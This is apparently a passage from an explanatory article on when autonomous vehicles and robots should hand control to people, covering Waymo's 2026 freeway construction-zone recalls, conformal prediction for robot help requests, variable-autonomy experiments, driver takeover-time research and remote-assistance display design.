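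Engineers can also check whether the input is unfamiliar. They can measure how far the current image lies from the training images in the model's internal representation, or train a network to reproduce normal images and measure its error on the current one. Either method may flag a scene that the classifier has labelled with great confidence. But both can miss familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement and may flag harmless novelties, such as a bus with a new advertisement.

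Because exceptional conditions are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one check in 1,000 takes place in an exceptional condition, and that the monitor flags 99 per cent of those checks and 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 checks it will raise 99 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be justified. The team can raise the alarm threshold so that operators handle fewer false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more exceptional conditions.

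A machine can also detect a problem but respond too weakly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled software in May 2026 because its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

In another case the car detected the condition and then lost track of it. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly in May for a police officer directing traffic at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove off before the officer had released it and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an instruction once the person giving it was out of sight. A human driver would assume that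 the officer was still there. A monitor therefore needs to remember an exceptional condition and have explicit rules for when it ends, which should not include losing sight of the evidence.

### Waymo's freeway incursions

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the entries to the cars' failure to recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to make the fleet more aware of closures.

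On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS News that he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance when the car sped up.

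Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. The company began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to the freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to make the car recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This is a sensible response to a doubtful detection, because slowing down does little harm if the detection is wrong and allows more time to respond if it is right.

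The new software did not end the problem. Tiền Phong, citing the trade site Carscoops and Waymo's later recall filing, reports eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. In one incident on 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) attributes that date to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars.

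On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which clears a stretch of road ahead for workers or an accident. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. The unusual part is how the patrol car moves and what that means for everyone behind it. A detector of unfamiliar objects would have little to flag, because the scene contains only ordinary lanes, traffic and a police car.

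Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways that same day. According to Tiền Phong, three more cars still entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, and the company added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. The DMV's published statements mention the events of 5 and 6 November but not the later ones, so the evidence that the tighter limits also failed is second-hand.

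On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the November incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions. It will reconsider once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with people behind the wheel.

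Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the company was still working on the permanent remedy when it announced the recall, though according to Tiền Phong all 4,488 affected vehicles had received an interim remedy by 11 November. The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand and follows the collision at the junction in May.

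Waymo does not say in its June recall report or July amendment whether any of these cars requested help, and neither Kelety nor CBS News covers the question. If the software failed to recognise a construction zone, the zone could not have prompted a request, though something else might have, such as an unexpected narrowing of the lane. If the software recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, the car had grounds to request help. The published causes don't show how many cars fell into each group.

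The two versions of the report differ on remote assistance. In the original, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised only "additional operational protocols". In the amendment of 2 July, it wrote that it had made changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This implies that remote staff could do less in the spring, but it doesn't establish whether they received requests or, if they did, whether they were unable to act on them.

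Twelve of the 13 spring entries took place on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so a fleet operator cannot treat their failures as independent. The pattern also makes it possible to catch silent failures from outside the vehicle. If a control room compares every car's position with official closures, or hears from the police about the first car, it can close the road to the rest of the fleet without waiting for any car to recognise the cones.

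### When asking is worth the cost

A machine with a usable estimate of its own chance of error should not request help every time that estimate is above zero, because operators' time costs money, passengers have to wait and the operator may also be wrong.

Let p_machine be the probability that the machine makes an error if it acts alone, and p_human the probability that the operator makes one. Let L be the loss from an error and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected loss of p_machine × L, and asking has an expected loss of p_human × L + c. The machine should therefore ask when

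(p_machine − p_human) × L > c,

or, equivalently, when p_machine exceeds p_human + c/L.

If the loss is 10,000 and the cost is 5, in any currency, c/L is 0.0005. If the operator errs once in 1,000 cases, so that p_human is 0.001, the machine should ask whenever its own error probability is above 0.0015. A poorly trained operator who errs once in 100 cases raises the threshold to 0.0105. The machine should then act alone at error probabilities up to seven times higher, because the operator's help is worth less. A company that cuts its operators' training should therefore expect to change its machines' settings.

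The machine can often stop instead of acting alone or asking an operator. Suppose that p_machine is 0.005, so acting alone has an expected loss of 50. Asking the good operator has an expected loss of 15 (10 from possible errors and 5 from asking), and asking the poor one has an expected loss of 105. If stopping in a quiet side street causes a loss of 20 from delay and carries a 0.0002 chance of the full loss of 10,000, its expected loss is 22. The machine should then ask the good operator, but stop if only the poor one is on duty. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane might carry a 0.02 chance of the full loss, which would raise the expected loss of stopping to 220. Acting alone would then be better than stopping or asking the poor operator.

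The cost c rises when many robots call at once, because each request delays the answers to the others. The loss L also varies between errors, and a team that uses one average value for scraping a bumper and hitting a road worker will get the wrong threshold for both. With a loss of 1,000,000 and the same cost of 5, the machine should ask as soon as its error probability exceeds the operator's by 0.000005, which in practice means whenever the operator is at all more reliable.

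No machine can measure its own error probability that finely in a single situation. A team would need about 2,000 representative cases without a single error just to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average error rate in a class of situations is below 0.0015. It will rarely have 2,000 examples of an exceptional condition. The rule also does not catch silent failures. If a car's software treats a closed lane as open and estimates the chance of error at 0.0001, the car will carry on under the rule.

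### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn unreliable confidence scores into a rule for when to ask for help, with a guaranteed limit on the overall failure rate. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. In one of their examples, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

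The language model receives a description of the scene and the instruction, then generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score. These scores may be badly calibrated.

To correct for this, the researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each. They gave each example a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. They then chose a tolerable failure rate ε and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. With N examples, q̂ is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and a failure rate of 15 per cent, that is the 341st score.

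In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. In an invented example, q̂ is 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay in the set and the robot asks the person to choose. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9, it is the only option left and the robot goes ahead. The robot also asks for help when no option reaches the cut-off.

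The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent, and in that case the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a worse model produces larger sets and the robot asks for help more often. An unlucky choice of examples could leave the true rate below 85 per cent, so Ren and colleagues set the cut-off more cautiously, so that the target would hold for 99 per cent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

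A task with several steps needs an additional method because the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it meets later. The researchers calibrated on whole sequences and scored each one by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. The guarantee then covers the complete task.

In simulation, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85 per cent, with 200 trials per method for each of three types of ambiguous instruction. The researchers then tried it on two physical robots and compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level. They tuned Simple Set to the same rate of correct plans.

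| | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot arm sorting toy food, target 75%** | | | |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| No help | 41% | 38% | never |
| **Mobile robot in an office kitchen, target 85%** | | | |
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| No help | 62% | 51% | never |

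KnowNo needed less help for the same success, but in the sorting task it still asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of the trials. In the kitchen tests, the robot had the right plan in 87 per cent of cases but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not whether the arm can carry it out. The method also assumes that the text description of the scene is accurate and that the person always answers correctly.

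In exceptional conditions, the method's main weakness is its assumption about where the scenarios come from. The guarantee holds when new situations are statistically similar to the calibration examples, and situations outside the machine's operational design domain probably are not. Even within the domain, the guarantee is an average. If 990 of 1,000 scenarios are routine and the set contains the right option in 860 of them, the method meets its 85 per cent target even if it fails in all ten non-routine scenarios. In some of the failures the target allows, the set contains a single wrong option, and the robot acts on it without asking for help.

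The failure rates in these experiments are far too high for a robotaxi. For a target failure rate of 0.0015, the basic method needs at least 666 calibration examples. With fewer, it cannot exclude any option, so the robot would ask for help every time. To get the 99 per cent assurance that Ren and colleagues used, a team would need about 3,070 examples. Labelling that many is feasible, as the researchers labelled 400 in a few hours, but collecting a sample that represents future conditions is much harder. Conformal prediction is therefore best suited to ambiguity within a well-sampled domain, and the team still needs a separate monitor to detect when conditions fall outside it.

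### Who should start the switch

In the examples so far, the machine has had to detect when it needs help. A person watching can also take over without being asked, and software can take control from a person who is struggling. Manolis Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared these arrangements on a remotely operated wheeled robot.

For the first experiment, reported in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 23 people take a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one stretch, artificial noise in the laser scanner impaired the robot's own navigation. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same object, which made driving hard. People either steered with a joystick throughout, clicked on destinations throughout and let the robot navigate, or switched between the two whenever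 they liked.

Operators who could switch between the joystick and autonomous navigation finished fastest, in 414 seconds on average, against 430 with the joystick alone and 484 with autonomous navigation alone. They had 0.57 collisions per run, about as few as the autonomous robot (0.61) and fewer than with the joystick alone (2.43). These operators had trained until they could complete an obstacle course without a collision, and they were watching one robot continuously.

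Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, then gave software the power to switch. A planner with an idealised map calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracted the robot's actual speed to get an error e_t, and smoothed it over time:

E_t = 0.06 × e_t + 0.94 × E_{t−1}.

Control was to switch when E_t, the smoothed error, passed 0.07 metres per second. The smoothing keeps a brief hesitation from causing a switch. If the error jumps from zero to 0.1 metres per second, the maximum in this system, and stays there, E_t passes the threshold after 20 updates.

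The researchers had tuned these values to match when people switched in the first experiment, but in a pilot the software switched far too often. They replaced the fixed threshold with a few fuzzy-logic rules, which use overlapping categories such as "medium" and "large" error. The new version switched only if the error was large and the robot was not reversing, since a reversing robot is probably recovering on its own.

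Sixteen of the original participants returned to the maze. In their earlier runs, when only the participants could switch, they had averaged 419 seconds. They now averaged 392 seconds when only the software could switch and 374 when either could. They also found the work easier with the software's help. However, the earlier runs had taken place seven months before in the same maze, so practice may account for some of the improvement. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run.

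The advantage did not carry over to a real robot. Twelve people searched part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals, which stood in for victims. They took 328 seconds on average when only they could switch, 350 when the software could switch too and 366 with the joystick alone. Only the difference between 328 and 366 seconds was statistically significant. The experiment had too few people to establish that letting the software switch made things worse, but there was no sign that it helped.

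Some operators drove the robot closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected that the robot was no longer heading for its goal and switched to autonomous navigation, and the operator then switched back. Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. Runs with more switches by the software took longer. This may be because the conflict caused delays, or because the software intervened more often for operators who were already slow.

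A designer could reduce such conflicts by having the software propose a switch and wait a few seconds for an objection, unless a collision is imminent. Chiou and colleagues suggest this kind of negotiation, and better prediction of what the operator is trying to do. Software that takes control when the operator stops responding is useful even if it never improves the average time, because an operator who has fainted or lost the radio link cannot start a handoff.

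A speed monitor like theirs would detect a robot stuck in a doorway but not a robotaxi driving along a closed lane, because the car is still making good progress. An operator watching the video might notice the problem, but a remote assistant who waits for calls from many vehicles isn't watching any of them. The people most likely to notice are those at the scene, such as Slade in the back seat or the road crew.

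A fleet operator can let passengers request a handoff through, for example, a help button in the cabin, and give police and road workers a telephone number to call. A human operator needs to assess these requests before the car acts on them. A nervous passenger may press the button for no good reason, and stopping at once in a fast lane could create a worse hazard than the one the passenger saw.

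## Allowing enough time for a person to take over

A machine can detect a problem correctly but too late for anyone to help. The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the moment when it is too late to act. Remote operators also need a time budget, and network delay uses up part of it. But researchers have measured takeovers mostly in driving simulators, often with participants acting as the standby driver of a level 3 car.

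### From the first alert to competent control

Suppose a driver is watching a film on a tablet when her car signals her to take over because a crashed vehicle is blocking the motorway lane. She has to notice the signal, look up and understand that the vehicle ahead is not moving. She then has to check for traffic beside her and decide whether to brake or change lanes. She puts the tablet down, takes the wheel and acts, then settles the car in its lane at a sensible speed. These stages overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she understands what is happening.

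Most studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first steering or braking input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. The reviewers decided against using hands on the wheel as the end point, partly because drivers take about the same time to get ready physically whatever the scenario, perhaps because they do it by reflex.

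Even a conscious input doesn't prove that the driver is in control, because someone who swerves towards a van in the next lane also passes the 2-degree threshold. In several experiments, drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

The rest of the manoeuvre can take much longer than the first response. *When Context Dominates* tested 38 drivers in a simulator, who took over for either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car in the left lane. It timed them from their first input until they stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. Drivers with no other task took about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.6 for the crashed car. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand made no significant difference to these times.

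These figures do not measure how much time a driver needs, because drivers with plenty of room may brake gently, and a pedestrian who keeps moving prolongs the manoeuvre. The pedestrian also came earlier in the session, so the drivers may have been better prepared for the crashed car. Still, a designer who allowed time only for the first input would leave out most of what these drivers had to do.

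### What 129 studies measured

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

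The best evidence of what affects takeover time comes from comparisons within a single study, where researchers changed one condition and kept the others constant. The table gives the average change in takeover time for some of these comparisons. The results for closed eyes and for traffic come from five studies or fewer.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
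| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to all 520 averages, in which each factor multiplies the expected time T. Take an urgent takeover at level 3 or above, with an audible request and a driver looking at a mounted screen. Adding the constant and the terms for automation level, sound, visual task and urgency gives

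ln T = 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766,

so T is e^0.766, or about 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device, the model adds 0.231, and if other traffic affects the choice of manoeuvre, it adds 0.182. The expected time then rises to e^1.179, or about 3.25 seconds.

Drivers who have more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so their slower takeovers do not mean that the longer time budget harmed them. Takeover time reflects motivation as well as ability. A fast average in an experiment with a short budget therefore does not show that the budget was long enough. Reported averages also sometimes left out drivers who failed to respond at all, which made the results look better.

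Practice also shortens the takeover times measured in these studies. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under several conditions, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time. The owner of a level 3 car, however, may get their first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful use. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their analysis to decide what time budget is safe.

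### Why the average is the wrong target

The times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds are group averages, and individuals vary more. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides about the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers.

A study by Körber and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review, can be used to estimate how slow the slowest drivers might be. Drivers travelling at 120 km/h had seven seconds to take over. In medium traffic, young drivers with nothing else to do took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so it is reasonable to assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On that assumption, half of such drivers would respond within 3.0 seconds, 95 per cent within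 6.0, 99 per cent within 8.0 and 99.9 per cent within 11.0. About 2 per cent would not have touched the controls within the seven seconds.

More drivers could be very slow to take over than the curve predicts, because it was fitted to data from alert volunteers and not from drivers who had fallen asleep. Small failure rates also add up across a fleet. If 100,000 cars each issued one urgent request a month, a time budget that was too short for one driver in 1,000 would be too short 1,200 times a year.

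Experiments of the usual size cannot measure rates this low. Even if all 4,556 participants in the meta-analysis had faced the same scenario once and taken over in time, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,500, with 95 per cent confidence.

### How much time to add

Liang and colleagues propose a time budget equal to the takeover time that the car predicts for its driver plus a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. To estimate the buffer, they subtracted the takeover times in ten studies from the budgets those studies recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds.

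This average depends heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. The recommendations in the review's table run from 5 to 15 seconds, and in eight of its 11 studies the recommended budget was the longest one tried or longer. In several experiments, researchers compared only two budgets, such as four and seven seconds, and favored the longer one. A result like that shows that four seconds was too short, but not that seven was enough.

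The reviewers also expect results to get worse when the time budget is longer than necessary, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it. They propose this relationship only in qualitative terms and say it still needs testing. One study in their review found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, so how early is too early may vary a great deal between drivers.

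The same three researchers had looked for the best buffer in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h, always seven seconds before they would have reached a crash. Traffic ranged from zero to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the drivers did memory tasks of varying difficulty until they were asked to take over.

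Nobody crashed. But in denser traffic the drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less satisfied with how they had done. Their results were best when five to six seconds remained after their first input, and most of them wanted a longer budget than seven seconds. The budget they preferred rose with the time they took to respond:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

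By this formula, a driver who responds in two seconds would need about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five would need about 10.4. For comparison, Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, according to the paper.

The finding about the five-to-six-second buffer is weaker than it looks. Every driver had seven seconds, so a driver could have six left only by responding within one. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of having more time from the benefit of being a quick driver or having an easy task. It also can't establish that a buffer longer than six seconds would bring little improvement, because almost no driver could have had one.

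The researchers used the drivers' preferences to derive a rule for adapting the budget to each takeover. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error in matching the preferences was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget, but no driver tried it. Oddly, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 would get only 8.40.

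Simulators limit what any of these studies can show. Volunteers may react more slowly because they know they can't be hurt, or faster because they know something is about to happen. In the Delft experiment, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car had started driving itself, so the experiment did not test drivers who had been reading for two hours or had not had a request for months. Zhang and colleagues think the effects may go in the same direction on real roads, even if the times in seconds differ.

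Few takeover times are available from real cars. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which the manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These averages are mostly shorter than the simulator results, but the setting may not explain the whole difference, because the drivers and what they were doing may also have differed.

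### Turning seconds into metres

A car can give its driver seven seconds to take over only if it recognises the hazard at least seven seconds ahead. The distance at which it must recognise the hazard is its speed multiplied by the time budget. At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), that is 194 metres for seven seconds and 278 metres for ten.

| Speed | 7 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
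| 60 km/h | 117 m | 167 m | 250 m |
| 100 km/h | 194 m | 278 m | 417 m |
| 130 km/h | 253 m | 361 m | 542 m |

The car also keeps moving while its software confirms what the sensors have detected. If confirmation takes one second at 100 km/h, the sensors must detect the hazard 222 metres away to give the driver seven seconds to take over. A bend or a lorry in front may hide the hazard at that distance, however good the sensors are.

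Suppose that a car can reliably recognise a stationary vehicle at 150 metres (an invented figure). At 100 km/h, its driver has at most 5.4 seconds before the collision. To give the driver ten seconds, the car must travel no faster than 54 km/h. A rule for adapting the time budget is still subject to this limit. If the car predicts that a drowsy driver will need 12 seconds, it must slow to 45 km/h before any hazard appears or get its warning from another source. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio messages between vehicles, which could report a crash beyond the next bend.

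The driver's usable time is shorter still, because in most experiments the time budget runs until the moment of impact. At 100 km/h, a car braking hard at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. If the next lane is occupied and the driver can only brake, a seven-second warning leaves 5.3 seconds to start braking.

The time available to the driver therefore depends on how the car detects that it needs them. When the reason is on the map, such as the end of the stretch of motorway the car can handle, there is enough time. A request two kilometres beforehand gives the driver 72 seconds at 100 km/h, and the car can repeat it. When the sensors have only just picked up the reason, the driver has a few seconds. When the automation fails suddenly, the driver may have no time at all, so the first response has to be automatic,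 as Bainbridge argued.

### When nobody responds

The car must also leave enough room to stop if the driver does not respond. At speed v and a constant braking rate a, its stopping distance is v²/2a. At 100 km/h, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 64 metres. If the request comes 194 metres before the obstacle, or seven seconds away at that speed, the car has to start braking 130 metres later, after 4.7 seconds. With a ten-second warning, it can wait 7.7 seconds.

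The system can therefore wait for the driver only until a deadline that comes well before the end of the nominal time budget. On the curve fitted to Körber's drivers, about 15 per cent would still have made no input after 4.7 seconds, compared with about 1.3 per cent after 7.7 seconds. The three extra seconds of warning make a large difference because they move the deadline past the period when many ordinary drivers are still responding.

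A car can also start slowing as soon as it issues the request. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in 193 metres, about a metre short of an obstacle 194 metres away. The driver can still take over at any point, at a lower speed and with more time to look around. The drawback is that the car slows to a stop in a motorway lane, so a design team would want this response for a blocked lane but not for every faded lane marking.

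An escalation plan can combine the two. In an invented example with a ten-second warning, the car requests a takeover and eases off the accelerator. After three seconds without a response, it makes the signal more insistent and brakes gently. If the driver still hasn't responded after ten seconds, it carries out the fallback, such as moving to the hard shoulder if the way is clear or stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. From then on, the car should not return control after a single touch of the wheel, since a startled driver who wakes during the manoeuvre may grab it.

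None of this helps if the failure is silent and the car never recognises the obstacle.

### What driver monitoring can add

A car that monitors its driver can start this process earlier. Steering and pedal sensors detect hands and feet on the controls, and cabin cameras can track the eyes and head. If the driver has fallen asleep or climbed into the back seat, the car can wake the driver, slow down or leave the motorway before a hazard appears.

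Monitoring can also enforce rules about what drivers do. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggested a mounted screen or head-up display as a safer alternative. A camera can detect a handheld phone much more easily than it can measure a driver's readiness to take over.

Predicting takeover time is harder. Liang and colleagues compared the kinds of data a car might use and rated steering and pedal sensors as widely validated. In their text, they describe camera-based signals of visual attention as consistently validated and ready for use, but in their table they class them as "emerging" and note that poor light or an obstructed view can disrupt them. They also class wearable devices that record heart rate or similar signals as emerging, and movement disturbs these devices' readings.

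A driver may be watching the road while thinking about something else. *When Context Dominates* recorded skin conductance and brain activity as well as driving. Compared with drivers who had no task, those who had done the memory task rated the work as less demanding and showed fewer bursts of skin conductance, which usually accompany arousal. The researchers had expected the opposite. The paper suggests that watching an automated car with nothing else to do is itself a strain, and that a structured, undemanding task might keep drivers in a steadier state.

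That would reverse the usual advice, and the evidence for it is weak. The drivers with the memory task did not finish their takeovers any faster, and they may have neglected the task to watch the road. But the result is a reason not to assume that an idle driver facing forwards is ready to take over.

### Whether to rely on a standby driver at all

Engineers disagree about whether longer warnings and better monitoring can make the standby driver's role safe. Some think cars should skip level 3 and go straight from systems that a driver must supervise continuously to systems that don't rely on a person as the fallback.

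The case for keeping the standby driver is strongest when the car can schedule the handoff. With a minute's notice before the end of a mapped motorway, a driver can finish a sentence, sit up and look around, and the car can take an earlier exit if the driver doesn't respond. Even with seven seconds' notice, all 57 drivers in the Delft experiment avoided the crash. Monitoring could screen out many of the slowest responders, and training could reduce the disadvantage drivers have in their first takeover.

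To give a longer warning, however, the car must detect the hazard earlier, and the hazards that leave the least time are those it detects late. Monitoring can identify a sleeping driver, but it can't give an awake one the understanding that comes from having driven the last kilometre. As automation improves, drivers get less practice and have less reason to expect a request to take over, the problem Bainbridge and Endsley described. Improvements in reliability may therefore make the slowest takeovers even slower.

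The disagreement is largely about what happens after a missed request. In the earlier example, 100,000 cars each issue one urgent request a month, or 1.2 million a year in total. If drivers respond too late to 1 per cent of these requests, and the fallback then fails in 1 per cent of those cases, the fleet has 120 dangerous failures a year. Halving either percentage reduces this to 60. The real figure could be higher than this multiplication suggests, because fog or glare can impair the car's sensors and the driver's vision at the same time.

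The two improvements count equally in the arithmetic, but a manufacturer that needs a very low failure rate will find it easier to demonstrate with the fallback. Engineers can run a fallback through millions of simulated cases and repeat the worst ones on a test track, which they can't do with drivers who have been asleep, ill or absorbed in a film for two hours.

A car with a fallback that good is effectively a level 4 car. Any other car depends on even its slowest drivers taking over in time, and no experiment has yet measured how slow they are. On this evidence, standby drivers are suitable for handoffs that the car can announce a minute or more ahead, but designers should not rely on them when the warning is only a few seconds long.

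## Designing the request and the operator's display

When a machine requests help, the operator uses part of the time budget to work out what help is needed. A clear request shortens this stage, but a poor one can use up the whole time budget or lead the operator to answer the wrong question quickly. Remote assistants depend on the display most, because they can't look out of the vehicle's windows.

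### What a request must convey

A request should state what the machine has detected, what it cannot resolve, what it will do next if nobody answers, how long the operator has, and exactly which decision or control would pass to them. The two requests in the table are invented.

| | Delivery robot to a remote assistant | Level 3 car to its driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected** | Skip blocking the pavement, with a 90 cm gap on the left | End of the mapped motorway in 2 km |
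| **Cannot resolve** | Whether the gap leads onto private land | How to drive on the road beyond |
| **Will do next** | Stay by the wall with its lights on | Slow down and stop on the hard shoulder |
| **Deadline** | None for safety; the delivery is late after 10 minutes | 60 seconds |
| **Passes to the operator** | Choice of route; the robot keeps driving | Steering, braking and speed |

A message such as "Obstacle: assistance required" would convey almost none of this. An operator who doesn't know what the robot will do next can't tell whether it is safe to leave it for a minute, and an operator with two calls waiting needs to know the deadlines to choose between them. The last entry matters most, because an operator may think they are only giving advice when the robot is waiting for them to drive.

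A driver with seven seconds to take over has no time to read five entries. An urgent takeover request can carry little more than a sound and a word such as "Brake". The display therefore has to show the rest of the information beforehand, for instance by drawing the vehicles the car has detected, but a driver absorbed in a film won't have looked at it.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's remote agents see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives. They can also rewind the video to see some of what they missed. Having both views can help agents find errors that the car could not report. For example, an agent may see a cyclist on the video who is missing from the 3D picture, an error that a display showing only the 3D picture would hide.

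Companies differ in how much control they give the operator. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice. May Mobility's agents suggest driving choices or approve choices the vehicle proposes that fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's agents can send a car a new waypoint or nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it directly at no more than 10 mph.

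Researchers have also tried different ways for an operator to give guidance. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents a touch-screen interface for sending a car high-level commands, which 14 experienced remote operators evaluated. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), Colley, Westhauser and colleagues had 23 people guide automated cars past roadworks by three methods, with up to four cars requesting help at once. These studies address how an operator should specify a route or a manoeuvre, not how to word a question about what the operator can see, which was the problem that arose in Austin.

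The display should also show how old its picture is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' average one-way transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

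In remote assistance, the operator's thinking time usually makes the video more out of date than the network delay does. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers less than 40 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, the median delay for Waymo's agents in the Philippines. If the agent takes five seconds to answer, the pedestrian covers 7.5 metres. The machine should therefore record which moment of video the operator was looking at, and discard the answer if something relevant has changed since then.

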